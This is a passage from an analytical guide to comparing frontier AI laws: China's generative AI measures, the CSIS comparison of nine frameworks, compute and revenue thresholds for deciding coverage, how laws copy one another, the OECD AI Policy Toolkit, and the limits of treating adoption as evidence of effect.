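|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | 8 | Yes, if a model meets all three conditions |
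| Japan | Yes | 0 | No |
| United Kingdom | No | 12 | No |
| Brazil | No; bill in the Chamber of Deputies | 18 | No |
| Chile | No; bill in committee | 0 | No |
| Kenya | No; bill in committee | 0 | No |

A map coloured by the first column would group Japan with South Korea and Brazil with Kenya. Ranking the countries by the second column would put Brazil first and Japan level with Kenya. The last column is the most useful for someone advising on frontier AI, and only South Korea has a "yes" there. Even that answer depends on whether any model meets the conditions and when the ministry starts to enforce the rules.

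A "no" in the first column also covers very different situations. The UK has chosen to test models without a general AI statute, Brazil's upper house has approved a general AI bill, and Chile's bill has lost political support. An adviser looking for evidence that binding rules are politically feasible would draw a different lesson from each.

### China

China needs separate treatment because it has its own frontier developers. It has regulated them largely through its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, so its main rules focus on the content and influence of online services.

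China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Providers must obtain training data lawfully and prevent illegal content. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator.

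A small public chatbot can therefore need a security assessment, while the Measures exempt a very powerful model that a company uses only internally. The American frontier laws instead use training compute to determine which models they cover, and they require large developers to report risks from internal use. The Chinese assessment also largely concerns content and data, so giving it the same tag as an assessment of catastrophic risk would make the two look more similar than they are.

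Separate labelling measures, in effect since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated material that could mislead people and hidden labels in file metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels. South Korea requires less. According to Jie, it requires clear disclosure for realistic content such as deepfakes but accepts invisible labels for other material.

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, effective 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, developing ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. These are tasks for the government, so a coder should not record them as new duties on developers. Before entering "no general AI statute" for China, a coder should check the National People's Congress's database for later laws.

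English-language catalogues cover China poorly. Stanford HAI counts one Chinese law and leaves out the measures on generative AI and labelling, AGORA's foreign coverage is patchy, and Schwab and colleagues left China out. Someone who combined all three sources still could not reliably tell whether China lacks a particular rule.

Translation can also obscure what a law requires. The Chinese term for the filing requirement, *bei'an*, can appear in English as "filing", "registration" or "record-filing", all of which sound like simple notification. But for generative AI services, the regulator reviews the submission before it lists the service. The record should therefore keep the Chinese term and have a separate field for whether a company can launch before the review ends.

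## Comparing policy options with the coded data

A comparison of policy options depends on which texts the researcher includes. In a 2026 report, the think tank CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI and found signs of an international consensus. Its results are a good test case because some of them change when different texts are selected.

### From records to a comparison

The comparison starts with a question narrow enough to answer from the records, such as "Should we make frontier developers pay for an independent check of their safety work, and which developers should we include?" This question identifies the fields to compare: whether the law requires an outside reviewer, what the reviewer examines and which criteria bring a developer under the rule. "How should we regulate frontier AI?" is too broad to identify them.

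The researcher then chooses provisions that serve the same purpose, even if their names differ. For example, a "safety framework" in California is comparable to a "safety and security protocol" in a Michigan bill. The Illinois compliance audit and the model evaluations in the EU's Code of Practice are only partly comparable, but they can go in the same table if a column records what the outside reviewer examines.

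The table gives each of the nine frameworks a row and each feature a column. Legal force and status have separate columns because a vetoed bill would have been binding, while a voluntary code can be in full operation.

| Framework | Who wrote it | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | State legislators | Would have been binding | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | State legislators | Binding | In effect |
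| New York RAISE Act | State legislators | Binding | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislators | Binding | Signed; first duties start in January 2027, audits in 2028 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | State legislators | Would be binding | Introduced; close to expiring |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | State legislators | Would be binding | Introduced; close to expiring |
| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Independent experts | Voluntary | In use by companies that signed |
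| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Governments and companies | Voluntary | Signed by 20 companies, starting in May 2024 |
| Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework | A company | None | Proposal to legislators |

Four of the nine (SB 1047, the Illinois Act, the Michigan bill and, with exceptions, the EU Code) would require some kind of outside check on the companies they cover. Of the three enacted laws, only the Illinois Act requires one, and its audit duty hasn't started. An adviser could truthfully report "four of nine", "one of three" or "none so far". The last step is to try counting in different ways like these and, if the answer changes, to report more than one result.

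### What the nine frameworks share

CSIS found four measures in all nine frameworks: developers write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess the risks of their models, and take steps to reduce those risks. Eight also require security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. CSIS found it surprising that Anthropic's proposal does not. Seven frameworks include whistleblower protections, all except the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments.

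The frameworks differ more in scope. Only SB 1047 would have put duties on computing providers. All the American texts cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. SB 53 added loss of control, and the New York, Illinois and Massachusetts texts followed. Only the EU Code also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation.

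Legislators dropped the most demanding ideas. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this duty. European legislators never seriously considered it, and experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

States have been less consistent about requiring outside audits. New York dropped the requirement, Illinois kept it, and California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. CSIS interprets this as a lack of agreement and suggests that Michigan's audit rule might be removed too.

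### Testing the claim of convergence

CSIS describes the four measures as an "emerging global baseline", although six of the nine frameworks are bills from American states, two of them by the same senator, and one is a company's proposal. The next table shows which of the measures discussed above appear in every text when the selection of frameworks changes.

| Texts compared | Measures found in every text |
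|---|---|
| All nine | Safety framework, publication, risk assessment, risk mitigation |
| Eight, without Anthropic's proposal | The same four and security |
| The three enacted state laws | The same four, security and incident reporting |
| All nine, with the EU AI Act in place of the Code | Risk assessment and risk mitigation |

Including Anthropic's proposal removes one measure from the consensus baseline, because the proposal omits that measure. The company's view is worth recording, but it does not show what governments have required.

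The last row matters more for the "global" part of the claim. The AI Act requires risk assessment and mitigation, but the published safety framework comes from the voluntary Code. If we count only binding law, the overlap between the US and the EU falls by half.

In October 2026, AEI compared only the three enacted state laws. Its list of their common features includes incident reporting, which is not among CSIS's four measures. Both lists are accurate for the texts they cover.

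Even measures that share a column in the table can differ in what they require. The "Risk mitigation" column covers both the enacted state laws, which require companies to follow safeguards they choose themselves, and SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. A researcher should split that column into "must describe safeguards", "must follow its own safeguards" and "must not release a dangerous model".

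The sample also leaves out governments that decided not to write rules for frontier models. The mapping of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues is a useful check, although it uses four different policy areas. Eleven of the twenty have at least one provision in every area, but only five have more than one in each, and most of the provisions aren't binding. Neither sample includes China. CSIS acknowledges that the Global South had no visible part in the process it describes.

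Laws can also be similar without having converged, meaning grown more alike over time. New York's law did converge, because its 2026 rewrite replaced several of its own rules with California's. Illinois adopted the shared definitions from the start, so its law is similar but isn't evidence of convergence. The evidence supports a weaker claim than CSIS makes, which is that three American states have nearly the same frontier law and the EU's voluntary Code covers many of the same topics.

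#### Checking the date and the cells

CSIS's analysis, which runs to June 2026, concluded that state bills were moving towards narrow disclosure rules and might be "locked in" by SB 53. Illinois was already an exception, and there have been others since. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would let the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps in California on "mandatory safety standards and oversight". A package of California bills reported in December includes emergency shutdown plans. None of these later developments is a new statute, so SB 53 may still become the model for most states. But a finding that shutdown duties have "lost traction" should include its date.

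Individual cells need checking too. The CSIS report gives Illinois a normal deadline of 15 days for reporting incidents, but the enacted Act allows 72 hours. A chart of deadlines built from the report would group Illinois with California instead of New York. The report also lists SB 53 as applying from January 2027, a year after the correct date.

### How many models a compute threshold covers

Suppose a government has decided to require safety frameworks and is choosing between California's threshold of 10^26 operations and the EU's 10^25. CSIS, citing the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two thresholds. On those figures, the EU's threshold would cover about eighteen models, six times as many as California's.

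The list that Epoch AI published with its estimates, apparently from mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that Epoch considered probably below the line but could not rule out. The CSIS count is lower even though it is later. A model's training compute can't fall, so CSIS probably used a stricter rule for what to include. The lists also disagree about particular models. Epoch's puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the California threshold, and Claude Opus 4 above it at 1.5 × 10^26.

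Most of these figures are guesses by outsiders. Epoch rates nine of the 33 as high-precision and gives no number for eight. If a developer hasn't published enough detail, Epoch often estimates the compute from the model's test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute was known, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The table gives a rough test of how much this could matter. It covers the 25 models that have a numerical estimate, under the assumption that every estimate not rated high-precision is off by that factor in the same direction.

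| Assumption | Models above 10^26 | Models at or above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimates are right | 2 | 25 |
| The uncertain estimates are 2.2 times too high | 1 | 18 |
| The uncertain estimates are 2.2 times too low | 5 | 25, and perhaps some of the 22 unclear cases |

The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the true range is probably narrower. But there is now evidence that the errors for Anthropic's models are. When Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models had used less than 10^26 operations, he added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. His figure includes training done after a model's initial run, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The state laws also count that training, so his figure can be compared directly with their thresholds.

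"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to the same post argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. One such model would bring the company under the state laws. Observers also disagree about which companies those laws cover. CSIS's list implies that SB 53 covers only xAI and OpenAI, while Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as examples under New York's nearly identical definition. The public lists of registered developers in New York and Illinois should partly resolve this disagreement from 2027.

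Forecasts of the number of models have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026, thirty by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. CSIS's count of three is well below that projection. Developers may have found ways to build better models with less compute, or they may have stopped publishing the details that outsiders need. The two explanations can't be told apart from the count alone. The threshold should come down if models need less compute, but if developers are disclosing less, the government needs the power to ask for their records.

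The comparison also depends on how models are counted. Epoch counts all models built from one large training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one. A regulator that wants a report with each new release could receive several reports for each model Epoch counts.

### Compute, revenue, capability and designation

Compute is only one way to decide whom a law covers, and SB 53 provides some criteria for comparing it with the alternatives. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, how complex that judgment is, and whether anyone else can verify it. The table applies these criteria and adds how well each coverage trigger works over time.

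| Trigger | Who it catches | Can a developer tell in advance? | Can outsiders check? | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers of heavily trained models, whatever those models can do | Usually | Only roughly, without the developer's records | Catches more models as computing gets cheaper; misses more capable ones as training becomes more efficient |
| Company revenue | Companies with large sales | Yes, from last year's accounts | Easily for listed companies, less so for private ones | Growth and inflation bring in more companies |
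| Measured capability | Models that reach a set level in tests | Not with certainty, because the tests come after training | Yes, with access to the model | Keeps up with efficient training, but the tests need replacing |
| Official designation | Models that an authority names | Only as far as the authority publishes its criteria | Yes, once the decision is public | Can follow the technology if the authority has enough staff and information |

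Thresholds based on training compute give the most advance notice. Large training runs need "considerable planning", including reserving computing power, according to the EU guidelines quoted by PPC Land. The EU's two-week notification period can therefore begin before training does.

Its main weakness is age. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the EU's figure dates from 2023 and that tens of models were expected to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the figure alone would spare ordinary models the extra duties, but it would also wrongly exempt more of the efficient models that Kaplan's disclosure describes.

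Revenue is easy to check but is a weak indicator of danger. It works best as a second test, to keep heavy duties off small firms. A new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing yet to sell would fall below a revenue threshold, which is a good reason to count spending too. Michigan's bill covers developers that spent over $5 million on computing for a single model and over $100 million on computing for all their models in the previous year.

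CSIS thinks Michigan's lower figure was aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model reported to have cost about $6 million. An earlier version of the RAISE Act tried to cover such models by naming distillation, a technique in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. CSIS objects that the next cheap and powerful model might use another method. Lawyers could even have argued over whether the clause covered R1, the model that apparently inspired it, because CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, whereas Epoch describes it as DeepSeek-V3 with further training.

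Capability is closest to what legislators worry about, but using it requires choosing a measure. Kaplan discusses one option, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that laboratories set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Laboratories also rarely publish their loss figures, so outsiders would find them hard to verify.

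Designation lets an authority weigh several kinds of evidence. The European Commission explains that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that act as agents. But designation leaves developers uncertain, and the authority may learn of a dangerous model too late.

California considered giving officials some of this flexibility. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). CSIS quotes a related clause on smaller developers and compares it to the EU's power of designation, but that clause only allowed the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal. A coder should therefore record the clause as "may recommend" rather than "may designate".

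Most laws combine triggers, so it helps to apply the rules to a few hypothetical developers. Each of these four sells one general-purpose model in California and the EU.

| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | California: basic duties | California: duties on large developers | EU: systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes | Yes | Presumed |
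| Birch | 6 × 10^25 | $5 billion | No | No | Presumed |
| Cedar | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Yes | No | Presumed |
| Dogwood | 5 × 10^24 | $30 million | No | No | Only if its capabilities qualify or the Commission designates it |

Lowering California's compute threshold to 10^25 would bring in Birch, a rich company with an efficient model. Dropping the revenue test would put the full duties on Cedar, which may not be able to afford them. Neither change would cover Dogwood, however capable its model is. The compute threshold matters most if a government is mainly worried about companies like Birch. To cover Dogwood, the government needs a capability test or a power to designate models. Even the EU's designation power wouldn't cover a specialised biology model, because it applies only to general-purpose models.

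### Why the laws resemble each other

When ten legislatures adopt the same rule, an adviser needs to know how the similarity arose. Their agreement is some reason to think the rule is sensible if each legislature chose it independently after weighing the evidence, but a much weaker reason if nine copied the first.

Copying explains most of the similarity among American state laws. In Bloomberg Government, three executives of Trustible, an AI governance company, wrote that the similarities between the New York and California laws "aren't accidental" and that both had inspired a bill in Utah. They expected more states to adopt the same framework wholesale. That would benefit Trustible's customers, but the dated versions of the two laws support the executives' claim about New York. California's revenue threshold for large developers was $100 million until amendments in 2025 raised it to $500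 million. New York's law gained a revenue test only in the January 2026 rewrite, at $500 million, so New York evidently drew on California's final text rather than the earlier drafts.

CSIS offers a different explanation, arguing that the frameworks "evolved together" because the same people worked on several of them. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto. On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the amendments based on that report. The Commission published the Code the same month, so neither final text can have been the source of the other, though ideas could have passed both ways through earlier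 drafts and conversations.

Companies also had influence, by example and by lobbying. The largest developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them, and a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cited by CSIS, found that these frameworks matched much of the EU Code. Legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", according to the California committee's analysis. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold, took away the attorney general's power over definitions and added exemptions. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reports that the bill was weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

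This affects how an adviser should read the common core. Its measures may appear in every framework because experts think they work, or because companies were already doing them and had little reason to object. The second explanation fits what legislators dropped, since shutdown duties, release bans and audits would all have reduced developers' control. Illinois is the main evidence that industry opposition doesn't always succeed.

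EU influence on the wording of American laws looks slight. The states use 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order, instead of the EU's 10^25, and they leave out the EU's broader risks to society. The "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread beyond Europe, can also work through companies without changing any foreign law. Schwab and colleagues summarise the debate about this. Sceptics argue that a developer can sell one model everywhere and prepare the extra EU paperwork only for Europe. Others reply that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. A researcher can't tell from statutes which side is right, and would have to compare what companies do outside Europe before and after they sign the Code.

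#### Measuring copied text

Researchers can test for copying by measuring how much wording two laws share. The method has four steps:

1. Take every dated version of each law and remove headings, section numbers and punctuation.
2. Cut each version into overlapping runs of, say, eight words.
3. Discard runs that are common in unrelated statutes, such as standard clauses on penalties.
4. For each pair, divide the number of different runs that appear in both texts by the number in the later one.

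If a later bill has 4,000 different runs and 2,400 of them are in an earlier law, the overlap is 60 percent. Repeating the calculation for each version of the earlier law shows which one the drafters probably used. Shared unusual details are especially strong evidence of copying, because two legislatures are unlikely to come up with the same odd definition separately. One example is the narrow class of employees protected in both California and Illinois.

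High overlap doesn't prove that one legislature copied the other, since both may have used a third text. The collection should therefore include company frameworks, executive orders and model bills. One legislature can also influence another without much overlap, because advisers can carry an idea from Brussels to Sacramento without its wording, and translation hides copied text almost completely. In those cases, evidence of influence has to come from hearing records, sponsors' statements and lists of who advised whom.

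### The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit

Some governments may prefer to start from ready-made examples. The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, still a pilot, matches governments with policies from other countries. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes it as a non-prescriptive guide for turning principles into action.

Officials can begin with a questionnaire on six subjects: governance, research and investment, energy and computing, data, adoption, and skills. They mark each policy as "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". The Toolkit then lists the gaps and suggests examples for each one from the OECD's AI Policy Navigator and publications. Officials who already know what they want can skip the questionnaire.

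A search program first collects documents that might be relevant. Three language models then classify each document by whether it deals substantively with the policy. The Toolkit can show a document if all three label it relevant with high confidence, and drops it if none labels it relevant. OECD analysts review the uncertain cases. The OECD hasn't yet calibrated the three models against a fixed set of human judgments. For each policy, users see at most three examples from their own region or ten worldwide. They can ask questions about one document at a time, with the source page beside the answer, which makes mistakes easier to catch than in a summary of many documents.

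The design follows what officials asked for in interviews and workshops. They wanted examples from comparable countries more than long lists, and said that carrying out a strategy was harder than writing one. The OECD plans to add factsheets on implementation.

Some features limit the Toolkit as a tool for policy analysis:

- "No" and "Don't know" are the same answer, so a gap can mean either that a country lacks a policy or that the official filling in the form had not heard of it.
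- The first version leaves out of the questionnaire any policy for which the OECD has no examples. It publishes a list of these, but a user who relies on the questionnaire will never be told that an untried option exists.
- Examples from the user's own region come first. Most binding frontier rules are American or European, so an African or Latin American official may need to switch to the worldwide view to find them.
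- Before the launch, staff looked for missing initiatives and added them. The Navigator had 2,297 by the time of the pilot, compared with just over 1,300 in July 2025, and part of that growth reflects better collecting, not new policy.

The OECD says it doesn't check whether the policies worked. The Toolkit presents them as facts about what countries have done, without grading or endorsing them. That is reasonable for an organisation whose members supply the data, but it leaves users to make the most important judgment, which is whether a policy worked.

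### Why adoption is not evidence of effect

A catalogue can show that a policy was politically possible in the places that adopted it, but not whether it reduced risk. For example, twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, so a table of signatures would show near-complete success. But CSIS cites a tracker by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. The Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. These groups set their own standards, which are stricter than most companies would choose, but they did look at the companies' conduct.

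The same caution applies to options that governments rejected. Nobody has tested SB 1047's shutdown duty, because the governor vetoed the bill. The duty's absence from later laws is evidence about lobbying and politics, and doesn't show whether it would have worked.

SB 53 might eventually supply better evidence. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Ziosi and colleagues describe this dilemma and see the disclosures that SB 53 requires as a way to ease it. A researcher could use those disclosures to study whether companies test more, fix problems sooner or report more incidents than they did before.

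It will still be difficult to attribute any change to a particular law. The usual method is to compare places that adopted a rule with places that didn't, but the same few developers operate in every state and mostly follow one set of safety practices nationwide. If their practices improve in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, there will be no similar companies outside the law to compare them with. The auditors promised under the White House accord may also bring about some of the improvement earlier. To separate the law's effect from the accord's, researchers need a record, starting before 2028, of what each company's auditors examined and what the company changed as a result.
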